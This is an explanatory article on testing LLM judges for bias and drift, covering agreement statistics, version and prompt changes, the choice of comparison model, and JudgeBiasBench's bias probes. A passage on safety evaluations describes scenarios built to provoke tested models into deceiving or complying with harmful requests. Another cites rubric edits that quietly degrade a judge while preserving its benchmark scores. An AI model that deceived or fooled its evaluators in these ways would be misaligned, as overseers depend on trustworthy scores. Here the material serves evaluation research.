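# Testing LLM judges for bias and for drift over time

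## What an LLM judge is and what it means for its scores to drift

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares outputs, usually those of other language models. The term also covers the prompt that contains the judge's instructions, the decoding settings that control how much chance affects its choice of words, and the parser, the program that extracts the verdict from its reply. Developers use judges when no simple program can check an answer, such as an essay, a summary, or a customer-service reply, and when paying people to read every answer would be too slow or too expensive.

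Any part of the apparatus can change a score. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang had two judges debate before giving a final verdict, and measured accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their parser recorded a vote for response A whenever it could not read a judge's opening verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. They therefore do not attribute the gain to the debate.

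### What a judge reads and returns

The standard early study is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay. When GPT-4 judged chatbots' answers, it agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

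That study described the formats still in use. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a question and two responses, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads a single response and gives it a score, such as 1 to 5. Either prompt can also include a correct answer to check against. On a small set of mathematics questions, including a reference solution reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20.

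The number of pairs to judge grows quickly in pairwise judging, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100. Pairwise judging also doesn't score systems directly, so leaderboards usually fit a rating to each one. The gap between two ratings, $\Delta$, predicts the stronger system's share of wins as $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$, counting a tie as half a win. A 100-point gap predicts a share of about 64%. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

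Judges also differ in how they produce a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates generative judges, which write out a judgement, a ranking or a score, from discriminative judges, which map an instruction and a response straight to a number. Some generative judges are general-purpose models with a judging prompt. Others, such as Prometheus-7B, are fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of judging. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues), fine-tuned judges often outperform prompted frontier models despite being smaller, and resist common biases better. Discriminative judges are usually called reward models, because developers use their numbers as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards higher-scoring responses. A shift in a reward model's scores therefore changes the behaviour that training encourages.

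### Where judges work

Outside training, judges are commonly used to monitor products. A judge scores a company's live interactions, a dashboard tracks the average score, and an engineer gets an alert when it falls. Safety evaluations also use judges. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source toolbox of alignment tests, on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios that might lead the model being tested to deceive or to cooperate with harmful requests, and a judge model scores the transcripts.

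Leaderboards give the best public record of how often judges change. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* covers GDPval-AA, a test in which judges compare the files that AI agents produce for professional tasks. The test began 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as its judge. After that model was deprecated, the company switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In June it replaced the single judge with a panel of three, and in September it updated the panel to Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In August it also moved three question-answering tests, which had each used a different grader, to a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. January and October scores on these tests therefore come from different judges.

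Artificial Analysis chose GPT-5.6 Luna partly by checking its verdicts against human judgement on two of those tests. Testing a judge in this way is called meta-evaluation. The tester collects reference labels from people or verifiable answers, runs the judge on the same items and measures how well the two agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The result applies only to that judge and those responses on the date of the test.

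### What "drift" refers to

Evaluation drift is a change over time in what an evaluation's scores mean, whatever part of the evaluation caused it. Judge drift is evaluation drift caused by the judge. System drift is a real change in the quality of the outputs being evaluated. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses "judge drift" and "system drift" in much the same way.

Other papers use "drift" differently, which makes the literature confusing to search. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, use "evaluation drift" to describe a change in human voters, and their study involves no LLM judge. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) treats drift as a limit on how long evaluation evidence stays useful, because the agent, its configuration, its vendors and its users all change and an old result gradually stops describing them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes "meta-evaluation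 drift", in which models that grade other models' grading come to agree with one another while diverging from human judgement. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), on English-language testing, defines "construct drift" as a change in the abilities people need now that AI helps them communicate, while the tests still assume unaided performance. It explicitly distinguishes this from instability in the scores themselves.

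### Four causes that are not a change in the system

The judge's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can change when a new model version replaces the old one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 score the same 220 research proposals under the same instructions. The newer version scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher on average. In a product, a provider may point a model name (an alias) to new weights without telling users. Requesting a pinned version, identified by date or hash, guards against this for as long as the provider keeps serving that version.

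The judge's prompt, settings or serving software can change while the weights stay the same. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* gives an extreme case in which ChatGPT scored the same eight saved outputs under three versions of the judging setup, and the mean went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10. The earliest version failed all eight for breaking the required format, and the later ones failed none. Eight outputs is a tiny sample, but the example shows how much one criterion can change a total score. Benchmark checks can miss subtler edits. *When Rubrics Backfire* found natural-looking changes to a judge's scoring instructions that preserved its benchmark performance but cut its accuracy on the intended task by up to 27.9%.

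Serving faults are harder to spot because nobody edited anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists several "silent bugs", including a different sampling default, a different chip or numerical precision, and a server that drops the end of an overlong prompt without warning. The list is about the model under test, but a judge runs on the same kind of software. A server that cuts off a transcript the judge should read causes judge drift, while one that cuts off a customer's question to the product causes system drift, because the product really does answer worse.

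Testers can separate the effect of a change in setup from that of a change in weights by varying one at a time. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) did this with models that review research papers. Changing the instructions and client software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between older and newer versions' acceptance rates stayed between 43 and 79 points.

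The responses a judge reads can change in ways unrelated to quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one by restating its list without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. With either of the weaker judges, a product could score higher because its replies became wordier, even though the judge had not changed and the replies had not improved. Fine-tuned judges face a related problem because they learned from the responses available when they were trained, which is why the title of Singh and colleagues' paper refers to "shelf life". A change in the responses is the cause easiest to confuse with system drift, since the system's outputs change in both cases.

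Finally, the human standard can change, which changes what agreement with humans means. Chen and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They kept only the 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%, and the share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

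Their explanation uses a threshold model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_a$ and $q_b$, and rejects both when $\max(q_a, q_b) < r$, where $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Raising $r$ produces more rejections but need not change which answer is better. Consistent with this, the stronger model's share of decisive votes was flat in 2024. The rise in rejections also appeared within the same voter over time, as far as a network address can identify a voter, and it remained after controlling for prompt difficulty and changes to the website. However, the records contain no prompt or answer text, and they cannot be used to distinguish a higher threshold from closer reading.

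People can also become more lenient over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that scientists rated the same idea 0.31 to 0.48 points higher in a second wave, although the statistical significance depended on how outliers were treated. A shift in either direction can make an LLM judge match human ratings less well, even if the judge hasn't changed. A judge tuned to match the acceptability votes of 2023 would probably have looked lenient to the voters of 2024, even with the same weights, prompt and answers.

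### One hundred answers, two averages

Suppose a team has saved 100 answers, which a judge scores from 1 to 5. The old version of the judge gives them an average of 4.2, and the new version gives them 4.4. Because the answers are the same, the increase can't come from an improvement in the system that wrote them or from a change in their style or subject matter. The averages alone don't show why the two versions score differently.

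The average over the 100 answers could have risen by 0.2 in several ways. Perhaps 20 answers gained a point each and the rest kept their scores. Perhaps 60 gained a point and 40 lost one, which would also change how the answers rank. Or perhaps the old parser failed on five replies and recorded zeros, while the new parser reads each of them as a 4. The team can tell these cases apart by comparing the two sets of scores answer by answer, provided it kept the raw replies.

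A rise in the average score could also be due to chance. Suppose the difference between two runs of the same version has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer, and the differences are independent across answers. The average difference over 100 answers then has a standard error of 0.1, so a rise of 0.2 is only two standard errors. The team should run both versions several times before drawing strong conclusions from it. If the new version arrived with a new prompt, the team also needs to run the old prompt with the new weights and the new prompt with the old weights.

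To tell which version is right, the team needs trusted labels on the same answers. If the 20 answers that gained a point deserved it, the old judge was too severe and the new one is more accurate. Otherwise, the new judge is too lenient. The date of the labels also matters. If people gave these answers an average score of 4.4 two years ago but give them 4.2 today, the new judge matches the old human standard but is lenient by the current one.

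A dashboard makes things worse, because the answers change as well. Say last month's answers averaged 4.2 under the old judge and this month's average 4.4 under the new one. The team runs the old judge on this month's answers and gets 4.1. On the old judge's scale the product fell by 0.1, and the new judge then added 0.3, so the apparent improvement may hide a decline. (Only "may", since the old judge could be misreading something new in this month's answers.)

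| What changed | Do scores on the frozen 100 answers move? | Measurement that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's weights | Yes | Old and new weights on the same answers, with the same prompt and settings |
| Judge's prompt, settings or serving software | Usually | Old and new setup on the same answers, with the same weights |
| Style, length or subject of the responses | No | Human labels on old and new answers, to see whether the judge's errors differ |
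| Human standard | No, but their agreement with new labels does | Fresh human labels on the frozen answers |
| Quality of the system | No | Old and new answers, mixed together and labelled blind by the same people in the same period |

Running the old judge again is not always possible, as the deprecations at Artificial Analysis show. Li proposes instead that the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchor items, while the product runs. Changes to the product don't affect these answers, so a sustained shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. But because the anchors' text and labels are both fixed, they can't be used to detect whether the judge has started to misread new kinds of response, or whether people have changed their minds about what a good answer is.

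## Agreement with human and verified labels

The oldest way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with reference labels. The meaning of the result depends on who or what supplied the labels and on the statistic used to measure agreement.

### What four benchmarks label

MT-Bench's labels are human preferences. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer its questions, then asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers and pick the one they preferred or call a tie. This produced about 3,000 votes, which reflect taste as well as correctness. Two people voting on the same pair agreed 63% of the time, or 81% excluding ties.

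*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark that tries to exclude matters of taste by using 419 pairs in which one output follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The authors checked every pair, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of them. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong output tends to look better. To make many of these, the authors found a second instruction similar to the first, then paired a weak model's answer to the first with a stronger answer to the second. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, partly because the authors had discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

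*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. The reason for the label varies. In the coding items, the chosen response is working code and the rejected one has a bug. In many safety items, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful text, while in 250 others the chosen response answers a harmless question that merely sounds dangerous. RewardBench includes all 419 LLMBar pairs and 105 pairs from MT-Bench, so a judge's scores on LLMBar and RewardBench are partly based on the same items.

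*JudgeBench* uses answers that a program can verify. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because one model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. However, the pairs are unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers.

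JudgeBench's scoring is also strict, because the judge sees each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin on every call would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt, about twice that rate, though Tan and colleagues describe the result as no better than random guessing.

### Cohen's kappa by hand

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two raters who ignore the answers will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

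$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Observed agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which the two raters give the same verdict. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the share on which they would match if each handed out their usual mix of verdicts at random. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding up the products gives $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

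Suppose people and a judge compare 100 pairs of responses, A and B. Both choose A in 43 pairs and both choose B in 42. In 7 pairs the people choose A and the judge B, and in 8 the people choose B and the judge A. Observed agreement is 0.85. The people choose A 50% of the time and the judge 51%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.51 + 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Kappa is much lower when the labels are lopsided. If the people and the judge each chose A in 90 of the 100 pairs, chance agreement would be 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

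### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of this kind is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgements. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0, and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could. Restricting reasoning matters most on JudgeBench, where Tan and colleagues found that o3-mini's accuracy rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 80.9% at high effort.

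Kappa was lower than raw agreement ($p_o$) for every judge on every benchmark. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's per-judge results. Its last column shows the gap that chance correction alone would produce if the labels were binary and balanced, in which case kappa is $2p_o - 1$ and the gap is $1 - p_o$.

| Benchmark | Mean raw agreement | Range of kappa | Mean gap, in points | Gap expected from chance alone |
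|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 | 17 |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 | 21 |
| RewardBench | 91% | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 | 9 |

The judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Norman and colleagues report the largest change as 14 places in their abstract and 15 in an appendix. Their kappas support 15, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

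Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the judges ranked 6th to 17th on MT-Bench are within about 0.03 of each other in kappa and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Llama's fall is too large to dismiss, since its kappa was 0.05 below the best judge's on MT-Bench and 0.59 below the best on JudgeBench. It predicted which answer people would prefer about as well as much stronger models did, but often failed to identify the correct one. GPT-4o fell from 8th to 18th, though part of that drop may be due to the disadvantage of judging its own pairs.

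Norman and colleagues also found judges that were repeatable but biased. They measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, over three to five runs on the same items. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of any judge, but when they showed it each pair in both orders, it favoured one position by roughly 69% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a split of about 62% to 38%.

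A judge can be consistent across runs and still biased by position, because if it favours whichever response comes first, it will do so every time. On JudgeBench, Qwen's verdict changed with the order in 37% of pairs, and its kappa was 0.29. Norman and colleagues therefore include a check for position bias in their proposed validation protocol. They found almost no length bias. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge, although they tried only one judging prompt.

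### How much of the gap comes from ties

The study's main finding is that raw agreement badly overstates how good judges are. Norman and colleagues write that on balanced three-way labels, such as MT-Bench's A, B or tie, raw agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. But with three equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 1/3, so the formula gives a kappa of 0.78 for 85% agreement, not 0.48. A kappa of 0.48 would mean that the judge and the people agreed only about 65% of the time.

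This happens because Norman and colleagues leave ties out of raw agreement but keep them in kappa. Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on MT-Bench show how much ties matter. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, counting a verdict that changed with the order of the answers as a tie. If verdicts are split evenly among the options, these figures give kappas of 0.70 and 0.49.

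Ties therefore account for more than half of the 36-point gap between 85% and 0.49, at about 21 points, and chance correction accounts for the other 15. Adding the ties before correcting for chance reduces their share to 19 points. The split is similar for the 21 newer judges in the table. On MT-Bench, chance correction would explain 17 of the 39 points, leaving 22.

Ties seem to affect the JudgeBench results too, even though the benchmark's labels contain none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88). Chance agreement should be nearly the same for both, since they were scored on the same labels and made so few errors. Gemini probably called more ties, which count as errors in kappa but are excluded from raw agreement.

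The gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement is small on RewardBench because the judges made few errors and the labels have no ties. Norman and colleagues instead say that the gap shrinks from MT-Bench to RewardBench because the labels go from balanced and three-way to imbalanced and two-way, as Cohen's correction predicts. The correction predicts the opposite, since fewer categories and less balance both raise chance agreement, which widens the gap for any given raw agreement. RewardBench's labels also weren't imbalanced in this study, because Norman and colleagues randomised which response came first.

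Randomising the response positions matters because the standard way of loading RewardBench for generative judges puts every chosen response in position A. A judge that is right 95% of the time then outputs "A" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is 0.

Raw agreement without ties is still a poor headline number, because it hides a real fault in judges that can't recognise a tie or that call one whenever a pair is difficult. But a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench doesn't show that a judge is poor, since the human voters' 63% agreement with each other gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. The best judges already agree with a human voter about as well as another human does, which may be why MT-Bench distinguishes between them so poorly.

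### Which people supplied the labels

A judge's kappa with human labels is easier to interpret when compared with the kappa between people on the same items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) bases its test on this comparison. On its 1,994 items, each labelled by three people, the average kappa between two people was 0.80, far above the MT-Bench figure. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of 0.80 or higher with the human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the human range. Correlation alone can fail to show that a judge scores every item too low by the same amount.

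A judge's agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on who gave the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated with the three experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the five crowdworkers' ratings at 0.03 to 0.07.

The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the gap. They seem to have consistently measured something else, and the experts predicted their ratings no better than the judge did. Using a judge model 64 times larger didn't close the gap. A team that reports "0.5 correlation with humans" therefore needs to say which humans it used. If it replaces its labellers between two tests, the judge may appear to have changed when it hasn't.

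### Agreement on rankings

Many users of judges care less about single verdicts than about which system is better overall. Averaging over many verdicts can cancel random errors, so a judge that often disagrees with people on individual pairs may still rank systems well. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

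A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical. With a tau of 0.8, 90% of the pairs are in the same order.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured both kinds of agreement using five judges, nine systems and 4,000 comparisons that people had also voted on. The median kappa with the human votes was only 0.22. But the median tau was 0.78 after excluding the judge that agreed least with people, which means that 32 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the human order. The judges failed a stricter standard that had been set in advance. The paper also notes that with only nine systems, tau can't show whether a judge's disagreements are random or favour particular systems.

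A high tau can also come from testing on systems that are easy to rank. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) examined eight automatic evaluations, most based on LLM judges. Their creators had validated them by ranking models of widely varying quality and comparing the rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. But developers mostly use these evaluations to compare similar models, such as two versions trained from the same base model with slightly different methods.

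Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated tau using only pairs of models whose scores differed by less than some margin. For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, tau was 0.87 over all pairs but 0.20 over pairs less than 2 points apart, about the size of improvement that recent papers report. This means the evaluation agreed with people on about 93% of all pairs but only about 60% of the close ones. Tau for Arena-Hard fell from 0.77 to 0.21 at the same margin. For MT-Bench, which scores out of 10, tau fell from 0.79 to 0.35 for pairs less than half a point apart.

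Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because the order of two almost equal models on Chatbot Arena is also uncertain, and some of the smallest margins probably include few pairs of models. Whatever the cause, the evaluation's high overall tau gives almost no support to a developer's claim of a 2-point gain. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in single verdicts, where GPT-4's agreement with people, excluding ties, rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

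This limits what a team can conclude after replacing a judge. Two judges might each have a tau of 0.87 with people and still disagree about which of two similar product versions is better, which is usually the decision the team has to make.

### Choosing the comparison model

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard save money by comparing every system with one fixed model instead of with every other system. A system's score is its share of wins against that model. If the fixed model beats two systems on every prompt, both score zero and their scores don't show which is better.

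Human votes have the same problem. Xu and colleagues used 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes to rank models only by their wins against a single opponent. They tried each of the ten most common models as the opponent, and the correlation with the official ranking was always below 0.6. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation, since each ranking uses only the votes involving one model.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the choice of anchor, which here means the model that others are compared with, not the frozen anchor items used to detect judge drift. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They then checked how well they could recover each judge's full ranking using only the comparisons with one model.

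Models in the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B gave a tau of 0.96 with the full ranking. The worst choice was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a tau of 0.82. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to rank the others.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if those systems get different verdicts against the comparison model. On average, 45% of prompts were informative when o3 was the comparison model and 61% when o3 Mini was, the highest share. To detect that one system wins 55% of the informative prompts, a standard one-sided test needs 617 of them (for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level). Since only some prompts are informative, a benchmark would need about 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini and about 1,372 with o3, more than Arena-Hard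 has.

They conclude that the comparison model matters about as much as the judge. Tau with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst comparison models, depending on the judge. This is a little unfair because there were 22 comparison models and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number of options. Still, many teams choose a judge carefully but accept the default comparison model, and these results offer little reason to treat the two choices so differently.

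For three or fewer systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more judgements than comparing each system with an outside model. For a leaderboard, they suggest comparing every system with a mid-strength model, tested first on a small sample of prompts. That model will need replacing, because one that is average this year may lose to nearly everything next year. But replacing it changes the scale. A system that won 60% of comparisons with the old model might win 45% with a stronger one, although neither the system nor the judge has changed. A leaderboard can measure this evaluation drift by scoring the same systems against both comparison models before it retires the old one.

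## Test items that isolate a single bias

Agreement with reference labels doesn't show why a judge makes mistakes. To find out whether a cue affects its verdicts, testers change that cue, keep everything else as constant as they can, and compare the verdicts before and after. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, applies this method to 12 biases and 18 judges.

### Bias and error

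The benchmark rests on a formal distinction. A judge $J$ receives an instruction $I$, responses $R_i$ and a context $C$, which covers everything else that frames the comparison. Each response has a quality $Q(I,R_i)$ that matters to the task and attributes $Z_i$ that don't, such as tone or formatting. An ideal verdict depends only on quality:

$$J(I,\{R_i\},C) = f(\{Q(I,R_i)\})$$

A real verdict may also depend on the rest:

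$$J(I,\{R_i\},C) = f(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\{Z_i\},C)$$

A judge is biased if changes in $Z_i$ or $C$ systematically change its verdicts while the qualities stay fixed. It makes an error if it misjudges the quality itself, through lack of knowledge or poor reasoning. For example, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it can't do the arithmetic is making an error, but one that accepts 7 only when the response cites an impressive-sounding textbook is biased.

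Two earlier collections, CALM and EvalBiasBench, used "bias" more loosely. CALM includes overlooking a fallacy, and EvalBiasBench includes a preference for familiar knowledge, as when a judge prefers an explanation of the idiom "breaking the ice" to a correct explanation of "I just kept the ice there". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* classifies both as errors. Its classification of the ice example is debatable, because a judge that consistently favours familiar phrases is systematically preferring something other than quality. CALM covers only generative judges, whereas JudgeBiasBench also includes reward models.

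### How JudgeBiasBench works

For each bias, the benchmark uses 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human choices between two responses. Each pair was changed so that an irrelevant cue works against the response people chose.

| Group | Biases | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority (citations), beauty (formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness (precise-looking detail) | A model rewrites both responses, adding the cue to the worse one and removing it from the better one |
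| Context | Bandwagon | The prompt adds a claim that most people prefer the worse response |
| Context | Superficial reflection | "Wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" appears between the better response and the worse one |
| Presentation | Position | The better response moves from first place to second |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better response gains an opening such as "I am a woman" |

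For every bias except length, the creators excluded pairs in which the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did any rewriting. Because rewriting a response or adding an identity could change which response was better, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged those pairs again, and the creators kept only the pairs on which it still agreed with the human choice. About a third failed this check, leaving 3,004 of 4,500. The 1,500 context and position pairs didn't need this check because their responses hadn't changed.

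Each judge compares every pair before and after the change. The Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR) is the share of its correct verdicts that become wrong:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

Suppose a judge gets eight of ten pairs right. After the change, two of those eight verdicts become wrong, while one of the two original mistakes becomes right. The BSR is 2/8, or 25%. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 70%, because the newly correct verdict offsets one of the new mistakes but doesn't count towards the BSR.

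### Results for three kinds of judge

The table gives the range of BSR for each kind of judge, in per cent. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

| Judges | Overall | Length | Formatting | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven prompted models | 10.2 to 35.2 | 11.2 to 66.0 | 12.2 to 42.2 | 8.9 to 22.0 | 12.7 to 29.5 |
| Four fine-tuned judges | 23.9 to 42.4 | 23.9 to 73.8 | 35.9 to 61.9 | 17.4 to 27.8 | 19.5 to 40.4 |
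| Seven reward models | 11.4 to 26.6 | 12.5 to 38.2 | 20.4 to 50.2 | 15.2 to 35.2 | 18.0 to 55.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate and Prometheus-7B the highest. The overall rates for reward models aren't directly comparable with the others, because reward models score one response at a time and so can't take the position, bandwagon and reflection tests. On the nine biases tested in every judge, the average rates, weighted by number of items, were about 8.5% for Claude, 11.4% for each of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1. A reward model with 8 billion parameters can therefore resist these cues about as well as a much larger reasoning model.

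*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* concludes that fine-tuned judges are easier to sway than prompted general-purpose models. This conflicts with Singh and colleagues' view that fine-tuned judges resist common biases better. But the paper's comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of size, since the fine-tuned judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters and most of the prompted models are far larger. Its results allow one fairer comparison, between Llama 3.1 8B, which had a BSR of 31.6%, and a fine-tuned version of it, Selene 1 Mini, which had a BSR of 23.9%. Fine-tuning seems to have made that judge more resistant.

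### Problems with the design

BSR counts every correct verdict that becomes wrong, whether or not the cue caused the change. If an unbiased judge errs at random on 10% of runs, independently each time, it will get about 10% of the pairs it first judged correctly wrong on the second run. Its BSR will therefore be about 10%, almost the same as Claude's. A judge that chooses at random will score 50%. Claude's rate on the concreteness test was only 1.7%, which suggests that its random flips are rare, at least on those pairs, and that noise can't explain its 22.1% on formatting. Running each judge again on unchanged pairs would measure how often its verdicts flip at random. If 6% of correct verdicts become wrong on those repeat runs, about 10 points of a 16% BSR can be attributed to the cue.

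Editing can have side effects that repeat runs don't reveal. Gemini's rewriting can alter more than the intended cue, and "I am black" is an odd way to begin an answer about arithmetic, which could affect the judge's score apart from any effect of race. A neutral edit, such as a paraphrase without the cue or an irrelevant opening like "I am left-handed", would help separate these effects.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) used similar controls to study citations. On one set of answer pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations and source labels 85.8% of the time. They then tested versions with only the source names, only the evidence text or only extra length. Full citations and source names had the strongest effects, so the extra text alone couldn't explain the preference.

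Another problem is that the cue is always in the worse response of a rewritten pair. A judge that marks down confident or well-formatted answers would score well on these pairs, although it is biased too. The benchmark's creators may have produced this bias when they trained judges on examples with misleading cues. Training reduced the BSR of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.9% to 10.8%, but the trained judge was right on 77.4% of the rewritten pairs and only 72.1% of the originals. A version trained without the misleading examples scored 64.9% on the rewritten pairs and 73.1% on the originals, so the rewritten pairs aren't simply easier. Putting the cue in the better response in half the pairs would test whether the trained judge learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer.

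The position test detects only a preference for the first response, because it starts with the better response first and then swaps the order. If 40 of 100 pairs are so close that position decides the verdict, a judge that picks the first response in those pairs gets all 100 right before the swap and 60 right after it, for a BSR of 40%. A judge that picks the second response in those pairs gets 60 right before the swap and all 100 right after it, for a BSR of 0%, even though 40 of its verdicts also changed. Starting half the pairs in each order would give both judges the same score.

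The filter probably makes judges that share Gemini 2.5 Pro's weaknesses look less biased than they are. The creators discarded any rewritten pair that Gemini misjudged, along with the pairs whose relative quality had really changed. The remaining pairs are ones that a strong judge gets right despite the cue. People could check the discarded pairs and restore the valid ones. The context and position sets were not filtered and probably include more pairs that are close in quality, so comparing their rates with the rest is risky.

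### Why estimates of length bias differ

Length bias in the same model can look negligible or large, depending on the measure. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between Qwen 3 8B's verdicts and the difference in length, but the model's BSR on JudgeBiasBench's length test was 41.2%.

The correlation comes from existing answers, which differ in many ways besides length. Often one answer is clearly better, whatever its length. If longer answers in the sample also tend to ramble or contain more mistakes, the judge's response to those faults can cancel out a preference for length. Adding words to an answer could therefore change its chances of being chosen even when the correlation is near zero.

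Padding tests for length bias directly and usually gives moderate estimates. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed, harmless piece of text to responses, the measured bias ranged from 0.55 for the weak Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. A capable judge can recognise generic padding and discount it.

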